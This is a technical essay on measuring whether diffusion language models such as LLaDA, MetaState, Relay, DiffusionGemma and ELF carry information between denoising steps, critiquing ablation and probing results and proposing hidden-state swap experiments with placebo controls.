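| | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 78.5 | 37.2 | 74.8 | 56.1 |
| Full MetaState | 79.5 | 39.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 |
| Without recurrence | 62.6 | 23.8 | 77.6 | 61.0 |

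They conclude that LLaDA depends more on the memory to preserve information, while Dream stays more consistent from step to step by itself. But they measured a slightly lower cosine similarity between the activations of consecutive steps for Dream (0.975) than for LLaDA (0.978), which is evidence against the claim about Dream.

The first half doesn't follow either. If the memory only supplied useful information, losing it would return LLaDA to the plain model's 78.5, but the score fell 16 points below that. The plain model has no memory, so a lack of memory can't explain the drop, and the modules that remained must have caused it.

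Xia and colleagues don't say whether they retrained this variant. They describe all the ablations as using the same 50,000-example training setup, which suggests that they did. But they describe this one as zeroing the previous state at every step, which they could also have done to an already trained model.

If they zeroed the memory of a finished model, the Injector received an input it had never met. In training, the first pass skipped the Injector, and every later pass gave it a memory with something in it. Zeros don't switch it off, because its normalisation layers compute

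N(x, t) = γ ⊙ RMSNorm(x) + β,

where RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size and γ and β are learned values that depend on the step. When x is zero, β remains. The Injector could then have gone on adding a signal to every embedding that had nothing to do with the problem being solved.

The drop is harder to explain if the variant was retrained. The Injector has almost no output at the start of training, so the model starts out almost identical to plain LLaDA, and training must have made it worse at GSM8K. This is possible because the model was trained to predict conversations with the true tokens filled in, but on the benchmark it has to build on its own tokens.

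Neither account makes 62.6 a measure of how much information the memory carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that an ablation mixes together. Deletion removes information that later computation needs. Spoofing inserts something misleading, so that the network treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's value with the best constant,

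a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. A constant can't depend on the input, so it deletes as much information as zeros do. Any extra damage from zeros is spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeros. Replacing a component with its average value did less damage than zeros, but still three times as much as the best constant.

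MetaState's results give a rough limit on the value of the memory's content without a search for the best constant. Skipping the Injector restores the plain model exactly, and plain LLaDA scores 78.5 on GSM8K with no information from the memory. The memory's content therefore adds at most about one point to LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy, compared with the 17 points that the ablation seems to show. For Dream, the variant without recurrence is a better reference than the plain model because it scored higher. Compared with that variant, the memory's content accounts for only 0.5 points of the 3.3-point gain on GSM8K. On HumanEval, the variant did slightly better than the full system.

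Dream's result is also uncertain because "zeroing the previous state" could mean either that the Injector got zeros, or that the Updater started from zeros and then passed the Injector a fresh summary of the latest step. Under the second reading, the result shows only that Dream doesn't need anything older than one step.

Xia and colleagues also measured the size of the memory vectors. The average norm was 52 on LLaDA and 31 on Dream, which they took as a sign of more active work between steps on LLaDA. Size doesn't measure information, but it could help explain the damage, because a module that writes strongly into the input can do more harm when its own input is wrong.

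### The numbers in the memory

Probing gives more direct evidence that the memory holds information. Xia and colleagues trained a linear scorer to read the memory just before the Injector used it and to rank candidate numbers. The candidates included the numbers in the question, the numbers already visible in the response, the correct value, and decoys of similar size. One set of targets was the intermediate values in the reference solution.

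They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all cases of 1 divided by the correct number's rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.583.

Four controls ranked the same candidates without access to the memory of the problem at hand:

- a random order;
- a scorer that received the same constant vector for every problem, and so could learn only which numbers are generally likely;
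- a rule that preferred numbers from the question;
- a rule that preferred numbers already visible in the response.

The table compares the memory with whichever control did best.

| Target | Cases counted | LLaDA memory | Best control | Dream memory | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | all | 0.663 | 0.434 | 0.664 | 0.473 |
| Intermediate value | not visible in the response | 0.588 | 0.363 | 0.546 | 0.349 |
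| Intermediate value | not in the question | 0.646 | 0.410 | 0.649 | 0.433 |
| Correct final answer | not visible in the response | 0.326 | 0.219 | 0.315 | 0.216 |

The memory clearly holds information about the calculation, and much more about intermediate values than about final answers. Xia and colleagues conclude that this information goes beyond the prompt and the text written so far. That is true in the sense that the numbers do not appear there, but they may still be derivable from the prompt and text.

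One of their examples shows the difference. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, along with cupcakes and cheesecakes, and the model has to find the total. Early in the MetaState run, the response reads "The cost of the donuts is", followed by 90 blanks. The donuts' cost, 204, hasn't appeared yet, and if the probe ranks it highly, that counts as a success for the memory. But every pass reads the prompt, which contains the 3 and the 68, so LLaDA could multiply them again.

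None of the four controls can multiply. They use the numbers in the text or general habits, so beating them shows only that the memory is better than a list of numbers. The missing control is the same probe applied to plain LLaDA's activations, recomputed from the same canvas without the Injector. Conditional probing could then measure what the memory adds to those activations.

That gain is likely to be much smaller than the gap in the table. The Mixer fills the memory from the last-layer activations of earlier passes, so anything it holds about 204 came from those activations. Those passes worked from the prompt and a canvas with fewer words than the current one, so the current pass can probably work out the same information. It could still miss a value that took several passes to work out, with the memory holding the partial results in between.

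The table's breakdown by visibility also lacks a separate row for values absent from both the question and the response, which are the ones that matter. The 0.588 covers values absent from the response, some of which may be in the question, and the 0.646 covers values absent from the question, some of which may already be in the response.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the numbers. On Dream, the probe did almost as well as on LLaDA, but zeroing the old memory barely changed Dream's GSM8K score.

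### Relay trains one pass to help the next

Relay carries a vector for each position instead of a fixed set of slots. After every pass, Rozonoyer and colleagues take the last-layer activations h, normalise them, and add them to the token embeddings at the next pass:

h ← f( Emb(x) + R(h) ),

where x is the canvas, f is the network and R is the normalising layer. The same h also goes to the output layer, which turns it into the probabilities for the current step. At the start of a run h is zero. In the small Sudoku model, R adds 768 trainable numbers to about seven million.

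Relay's circuit is nearly the same as Loopholing's, described earlier, and the main difference is in training. Rozonoyer and colleagues run two passes in a row from a partly filled canvas, revealing the true tokens between passes at positions where the network was confident. The loss is the sum of the two passes' errors, L₁ + L₂. Ordinary training would use L₂ to improve only the second pass. In Relay, the correction from L₂ also travels back through h into the first pass, a procedure called backpropagation through time, so the first pass learns to produce a vector that makes the second more accurate. In the control version, a "stop-gradient" blocks that route, so the network can learn to read the vector but is not directly trained to write a useful one.

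Unlike most self-conditioned models, full Relay leaves this route open, so training can reward the model for turning the vector into a private code. Because h must also produce the current predictions, it stays partly tied to tokens. But in the Sudoku model, h has 384 dimensions and the vocabulary has only 17 tokens, so at least 367 directions of h have no effect on those predictions. Translating the vector into tokens, as Engels and colleagues did with DiffusionGemma's, would miss any information in those directions.

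### Sudoku with and without the two-step gradient

Rozonoyer and colleagues trained four versions of the same small network from scratch, with three seeds each. The "Rollout" version is trained on boards that the network has partly filled in based on its own confidence, but it carries no vector between steps. The table shows the share of hard puzzles solved and the average number of passes for the variant whose input and output layers share weights.

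| Version | Vector carried? | Gradient across two passes? | Solved | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard masked training | no | no | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Rollout | no | no | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| Relay with stop-gradient | yes | no | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Full Relay | yes | yes | 62.7% | 7.4 |

Adding the vector raised the score by 20 points and cut the number of passes by about 40 per cent. Letting the gradient through it added another four points. According to the companion post from UMass IESL, training the vector to be useful is the dominant effect, but these figures suggest that adding the vector matters more. With separate input and output layers, the gradient added 2.6 points, and the stop-gradient version varied by about 3 points between seeds.

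To explain what the model learns from the gradient, Rozonoyer and colleagues counted how often the final board was legal on 2,000 puzzles that people can solve by deduction, without trial and error. A board is legal if no row, column or box repeats a digit. Full Relay produced legal boards 74.8 per cent of the time and the stop-gradient version 70.7 per cent.

This is the same as the solving rate, because each puzzle has exactly one solution and the clues stay fixed, so a complete board without repeats must be the solution. Averaging the reported solving rates of the two weight-sharing variants on these puzzles gives the same 74.8 and 70.7 per cent. The legality figures therefore show that full Relay solves more puzzles, but not why. A separate count of rule violations over the course of a run is a little more informative. Full Relay made 15 per cent fewer, 0.90 per puzzle against 1.06.

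Training across more than two passes didn't help. On a larger set of puzzles, accuracy was 64.8 per cent with two passes, 64.4 with three and 63.6 with four. Information may still survive longer than two steps even in a model trained across only two passes, because each pass reads the old vector and can copy parts of it into the new one.

### One more problem solved without the vector

The researchers also retrained Fast-dLLM v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 200 training steps on code and mathematics. Its sampler writes a token as soon as the network gives it a probability above 0.85, so a more confident network needs fewer passes.

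| Version | HumanEval solved | Passes | MBPP solved | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4% | 178.1 | 46.8% | 133.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4% | 130.7 | 43.9% | 84.8 |
| Rollout, no vector | 42.7% | 118.4 | 46.6% | 76.6 |
| Relay with stop-gradient | 38.4% | 104.4 | 43.1% | 80.1 |
| Full Relay | 42.1% | 88.3 | 46.6% | 78.8 |

Relay solved more HumanEval problems than ordinary fine-tuning, with 32 per cent fewer passes. Only the comparison with Rollout isolates the vector's effect, and the companion post omits it. Rollout solved 70 of the 164 problems and Relay solved 69, so the vector did not improve accuracy, but Relay used a quarter fewer passes. On MBPP, the two solved the same share, and Rollout used slightly fewer passes. On a stricter version of MBPP with more tests, Relay solved 41.5 per cent and Rollout 39.9 per cent.

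Each row comes from a separately trained model, so the differences between rows combine the effect of what the vector carries during generation with the effect of training alongside a vector on the rest of the network. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows how large the training effect might be. Zhong and colleagues used attention to feed LLaDA's last-layer activations into the first layer of the next pass, with a stop-gradient. LLaDA-Base's GSM8K score rose from 64.8 to 70.1 when they trained only the new modules, and to 79.2 when they also retrained the rest of the model. Their baseline had no fine-tuning, so some of the extra nine points may come from the reasoning examples they trained on. A copy fine-tuned without the memory, like Rollout, would separate the effect of those examples from the effect of training with the memory.

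### A control with a known answer

The obvious next experiment is to remove the vector from a trained Relay model during generation. Rozonoyer and colleagues do not report this experiment, and they leave to future work what the vector encodes and whether it can be probed. Setting the vector to zero would risk the same problem as in MetaState, because Relay receives a zero vector only at the start of each run. A score below Rollout's 38.7 per cent would be a sign of spoofing.

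A safer test would replace the vector with one recomputed from the current board, as in the tests of self-conditioning. The Sudoku score would probably not fall much, since the clues determine the whole solution. A Relay model trained on Sudoku is therefore a good positive control for computation carried between steps, but a poor one for information missing from the text.

A stronger positive control would use a fact that the text can't supply. For example, the prompt could contain a random digit during the first pass only, and the model would have to write that digit at the end. Ordinary LLaDA would be right one time in ten, because neither the canvas nor the remaining prompt would indicate the digit. After some training on the task, a model with a memory could be right nearly every time, and the memory would then have to hold about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) that the visible state lacks.

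Because the experimenter would know the correct figure, this would test the measuring method as well as the model. A method that returned 1 bit would be missing most of the information, and one that returned 5 would be counting something else. The experimenter could then include a digit in only one run in a hundred, and find how rare the signal can get before the method stops detecting it.

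## Swapping hidden states between runs with identical tokens

In their June 2026 audit of DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues listed activation patching across denoising steps, the general form of the swap test, as an open problem. The August 2026 edits to DiffusionGemma's token probabilities were close to a swap, but they changed a few guesses within one run's vectors. A full swap keeps the tokens fixed and inserts a state the model produced by itself in another run.

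### The procedure

Google DeepMind lists three inputs to each of DiffusionGemma's denoising steps: the canvas, the stored results for the prompt, and the self-conditioning vectors. A swap changes only the self-conditioning vectors and holds the other two fixed. The prompt should have an answer that fits in one canvas, because only text passes from one canvas to the next.

1. Run the prompt with one random seed (run A) and stop after, say, step 5. Save the canvas x_A, the vectors S_A and the step number, which sets the temperature. Also save the network's top predictions, because the stopping rule compares them with those of the next pass.
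2. Run the same prompt with another seed (run B), stop at the same step and save S_B.
3. Run the next pass on x_A with S_A and record the probabilities p at every position.
4. Run the same pass on x_A with S_B and record the probabilities q.
5. Let both versions finish with the same random draws, and compare their answers.

Steps 3 and 4 give the divergence, which is the total variation distance averaged over the canvas:

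D = (1/256) · Σᵢ ½ Σᵥ | pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v) |,

where i runs over positions and v over the vocabulary. Step 5 gives the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes.

As in the LLaDA control, the first pass gives the cleaner comparison, because the two versions may write different tokens after it. D is an average over the canvas, so it can hide an important change. If the swap completely changes one token and leaves the other 255 alone, D is only 0.004, so the experimenter should also record the divergence at the answer's position.

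If the program draws a random token only for each position that the sampler rejects, one extra rejection puts the two versions' random draws out of step. Assigning a random number to every position and step in advance avoids this. Different noise alone can change much of the final text. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) ran ELF-B, a released version of the continuous model ELF, four times from each of 256 starting points, with different noise added along the way. The final texts agreed on 29.9 per cent of tokens on average, although the carried state had not been changed.

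Randomness is easier to remove in left-to-right models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) always picks the most probable token, so any change in the answer comes from the inserted state. Doing the same in DiffusionGemma would leave some randomness, because its sampler also fills rejected positions with random tokens.

### Controls for damage

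Inserting S_B gives the network information from run B, but it also disturbs the network, and either could change the answer. Three controls help separate these effects.

Putting the saved state S_A back unchanged runs the same code as a real swap, so any difference from the uninterrupted run is the noise floor.

To measure the effect of disturbance alone, a control can add a random change to S_A that is as long as S_B − S_A. This is fairer than replacing S_A with a random state of the same length, which can change the state much more than the swap does. For example, if S_A and S_B both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 4.5 apart, whereas a random vector of length 10 would be about 14 from S_A. The swap would then look harmless by comparison.

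A state taken at the same step from an unrelated prompt is typical for the network but contains no information about the problem. If swapping it in changes the answer as often as swapping in S_B does, the swap is probably just disrupting the computation.

The direction of the change is also informative. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run their layers repeatedly, tests whether its state swaps produce the result expected from the inserted state or only make the model worse. If run A was going to output 9 and run B was going to output 8, inserting B's state, S_B, into run A should raise the probability of 8, while a random change should favour no particular number.

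Comparing swapped runs only with run A can hide most of a hidden state's effect, as an experiment on an image model shows. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a model that denoises a picture together with vectors describing its content, some local and one global. The researchers kept run A's partial picture and label but inserted run B's vectors, either the local ones alone or the local and global ones together. When they swapped early in the run, including the global vector moved the final picture only 0.029 further from A's on the study's scale, but the pictures from the two kinds of swap were 0.441 apart. With later swaps, that distance fell to 0.152.

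### Getting two runs onto one canvas

Two natural runs of DiffusionGemma almost never have the same canvas. After the first pass, the sampler typically fills about 242 positions with random tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000. The chance that two runs draw the same token at every one of these positions is about 1 in 10¹³¹¹. Even with only one random token left, the chance of a match is 1 in 262,000. By the time the canvases match, the text is nearly finished and the vectors probably match too.

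The simplest way to make the tokens match is to pair S_B with A's canvas, as in the procedure above. However, this pair may be unlike anything in training, where the extra input usually comes from the same noisy text. For example, DiffusionGemma's canvas could read "The tower is in" while S_B predicts a sentence that starts with "Paris". If Gao is right that DiffusionGemma uses its vectors to tell real tokens from placeholders, a mismatched S_B could make it treat A's real tokens as noise. Swapping only the rows at placeholder positions would reduce this mismatch.

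It should also be possible to get matching canvases without forcing anything. The placeholders are noise, so an experimenter can give both runs the same ones, and each run on its own is still an ordinary run. Only the accepted tokens and their positions then have to match by chance. This is most likely after the first pass, when the sampler accepts only the few tokens the network is most confident about, such as padding after a short answer. The vectors still differ because the runs started from different random canvases. This difference might be small, however, so a null result would show only that differences of that size don't matter at that step.

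Runs are easier to match in masked models with a memory. In the random-digit task proposed for MetaState and Relay, the prompt could contain a 3 in the first run and a 7 in the second during the first pass. From the second pass on, both runs would have the same prompt and could have the same blank canvas, so only the memory would differ. If the model uses its memory, the first run should answer 7 after receiving the second run's memory state.

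### How large the noise floor is

The noise floor depends on the software and has to be measured for each set-up. In the image study, additional runs reproduced every unswapped A and B picture exactly. The resumed LLaDA runs also matched exactly, but the left-to-right models did not give exactly the same results with and without a cache.

DiffusionGemma could have a higher noise floor than a dense model because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a tiny rounding difference could change which sub-networks process a token. Running every version of a swap with the same batch size, hardware and number format should reduce this noise, and repeating the unchanged version many times measures what remains. If 400 repeats produce no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent (3 divided by 400), a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence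 interval.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter collects 400 canvases from short problems on which runs A and B end with different answers. The experimenter inserts four states into each one and gets these results:

| State inserted into run A | Answers that changed | Changed to run B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's own, unchanged | 8 (2%) | 1 |
| A's own plus a random change of equal size | 20 (5%) | 3 |
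| From an unrelated prompt | 28 (7%) | 4 |
| B's | 60 (15%) | 45 |

The flip rate is 15 per cent, which is 13 points above the noise floor of 2 per cent. The random change is a fairer baseline because it disturbs the network by the same amount. The flip rate is 10 points higher than with the random change.

Both versions use the same 400 canvases, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagree. Suppose 10 answers changed in both versions, 50 only with B's state and 10 only with the random change. The standard error of the difference is

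√( 50 + 10 − (50 − 10)² / 400 ) / 400 = 0.0187,

or 1.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 times that on either side, which gives 6.3 to 13.7 points. It excludes zero, so B's state did more than a random disturbance. With 40 canvases and the same proportions, the interval would be about −1.6 to 21.6 points, and the experiment would settle nothing.

The last column is stronger evidence about what the vectors contain. Three-quarters of the answers that changed with B's state became B's answer, compared with 3 of 20 for the random change. The 340 answers that stayed the same don't show that the vectors held no information in those runs. By step 5, the canvas might already have determined the answer, or the network might have worked it out again from the prompt. Repeating the swap at several steps would help show when the vectors matter.

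### Swapped predictions in ELF

Du and Ma ran a test close to this one on ELF, a diffusion language model. They kept the random noise the same and changed only the prediction fed back into the network from step 14 to step 22. They used 256 samples of 32 steps each.

| Prediction fed back, steps 14–22 | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|
| The sample's own | 24.5 |
| The sample's own, frozen at an earlier step | 32.7 |
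| Zeros | 42.6 |
| Another sample's | 21.2 |

Freezing the prediction is a mild swap, since the inserted state comes from the same run a few steps earlier. It did about half as much damage as replacing the prediction with zeros, so even an old prediction was useful.

After the swap with another sample, 24.2 per cent of the text's four-word sequences were repeats and its vocabulary was much narrower, even though the swap seems to improve the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that ELF's perplexity falls as repetition rises, and traced the repetition to self-conditioning. Strengthening the fed-back prediction increased repetition, and subtracting one fixed direction from the prediction at every step cut repeated four-word sequences in ELF-B from 7.28 to 4.48 per cent.

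The most informative comparison changed the vector for only three steps at a time. Near the end of the run, replacing it with zeros raised perplexity by 1.7, while replacing it with another sample's prediction raised perplexity by 63.9. The swap shows that the network was still reading the vector, although it could work without it. The ablation alone would have suggested that the vector hardly mattered. This resembles the third model in the earlier worked example, which reads a carried bit that duplicates a visible token.

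Du and Ma's swap corresponds to the unrelated-prompt control, because the other samples were different texts. It shows that the network uses its self-conditioning input. However, they measured the quality of the text and not whether it moved towards the other sample's text, so the swap can't show whether the effect came from the other sample's content or from damage to the input. It also can't show information beyond the visible tokens, because ELF has no visible tokens between steps.

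Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the effect of a single swap may fade. They modelled the average fed-back prediction near the point where ELF settles into repetition. With everything else held fixed, each pass multiplies a small difference by a factor below one, and differences along the repetition direction shrink most slowly. If the factor were 0.8, about a third of the difference would remain after five passes and about a tenth after ten. In a real run, the sampler also writes the difference into the noisy text, where it can last longer. A swap test should therefore measure the effect on the next pass as well as on the final answer.

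### Swapping an intermediate result in CODI

The best-designed swaps come from models that reason in vectors instead of text. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains a model to produce a few vectors in place of a written chain of thought. Their version had three layers and six such vectors. Its task was to take three numbers and calculate

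s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 27.

Liang and Pan changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and then copied activations from the correct run into the changed one, one layer and position at a time. Copying at the marker just before the vectors, after the second layer, restored every answer. Copying at the first vector restored about 80 per cent of answers and at the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Copying at the later vectors restored none, although decoding the vectors directly into tokens had found s₂ in all six, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. Whether s₂ could be decoded from a vector was therefore a poor guide to whether copying activations there would change the answer.

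Liang and Pan also swapped hidden states between prompts with the same x₃ but different s₂. With inputs 5, 4 and 2, for example, s₂ is 21 and the answer is 43. Inserting that run's state into the first run should change its answer from 27 to 43 if the network uses s₂. They found that the inserted states flipped the prediction mainly at the opening marker and the first two vectors.

In a further test, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading the vectors and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Letting the answer position read any one of the first four vectors restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore held a usable copy of s₂, even though changing one of them had no effect, presumably because the network could still read the others. Neighbouring rows of S in DiffusionGemma could duplicate each other in the same way, so the first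 experiment should swap all 256 rows together.

The choice of problems also affects the flip rate. If x₃ is 10, then s₂ values of 13 and 18 both lead to 31, so swapping one for the other can't change the answer even if the network reads it perfectly. An experimenter should keep only pairs where the inserted state should lead to a different answer.

The CODI design's use of two different prompts won't transfer easily to diffusion models. The prompts contained different numbers, so the inserted s₂ contradicted the visible text. Swapping between two diffusion runs of a single prompt avoids the contradiction, but a sum has the same intermediate results in both runs, so there is nothing useful to swap. A diffusion version would need prompts with several good answers, such as the letter task from the August edits, or a fact that disappears from the text. CODI also keeps its earlier vectors available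 until it answers, while DiffusionGemma overwrites S after every pass.

### A reasoning state in a run that doesn't reason

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) transferred hidden states between runs of ordinary left-to-right models. They ran each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. They then copied the activations at one token of the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

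LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 per cent without. For 99.5 per cent of them, at least one inserted state led to the right answer, but each problem had many chances to succeed. With 16 layers and a 100-token chain of thought, for example, there would be 1,600 attempts. The success rate of individual attempts, about 20 to 31 per cent depending on the layers, is a better measure.

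Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced the states behind successful attempts with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 per cent still gave the right answer. That is more than twice the accuracy of the direct-answer prompt, so disturbance alone can help. The control favours the real states because it tested only attempts that had already worked, including any that succeeded by luck. Trying random vectors at every position and layer would be a fairer comparison.

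The inserted states also may not have contained the answers. States taken from verbs succeeded more often than states taken from numbers used in the calculation (41.8 per cent against 13.2 per cent), and more often led the model to write out its reasoning. A state could work by making the model reason step by step, so that it does the arithmetic in the visible text. The same could happen in DiffusionGemma if a swapped state made the model start a longer explanation that continued into the next canvas. Keeping the answer within one canvas and measuring the first pass after the swap would largely avoid this.

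### Testing against a placebo

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, built the placebo into their measure. They replaced a left-to-right model's activations at its reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They then did the same at equally many random positions outside the reasoning. If the two drops are d and c, their index for a layer is

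(d − c) / (d + c),

with a minimum of zero. They also set the index to zero when d + c was below a fixed floor, on the grounds that a tiny drop is mostly noise. A drop of 2.0 against a placebo drop of 0.5 gives 0.6.

The average ranged from 0.123 for a small mixture-of-experts model to zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, and the larger phi-4, which had no special training for reasoning, scored 0.0065. But the index doesn't show the size of the effect, because drops of 0.2 and 0.05 also give 0.6 if they exceed the floor. Because negative values are cut off, random variation can only raise the average. A layer counted as active if its average over the prompts was above zero, so a positive value on a single prompt, even by chance, could be enough.

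A diffusion experiment could use the same placebo by swapping rows of S that should not affect the answer, such as those at padding positions. But it should keep the negative differences and estimate its floor from repeated runs instead of choosing it in advance.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that the model did not use its reasoning, because earlier layers may already have copied the information to other positions. The same problem can occur across denoising steps. If the vectors carried a decision at step 4 and the sampler wrote it on the canvas at step 5, a swap at step 6 would not detect it. The experimenter would have to swap at every step, starting with the first, to catch the decision while it existed only in the vectors.
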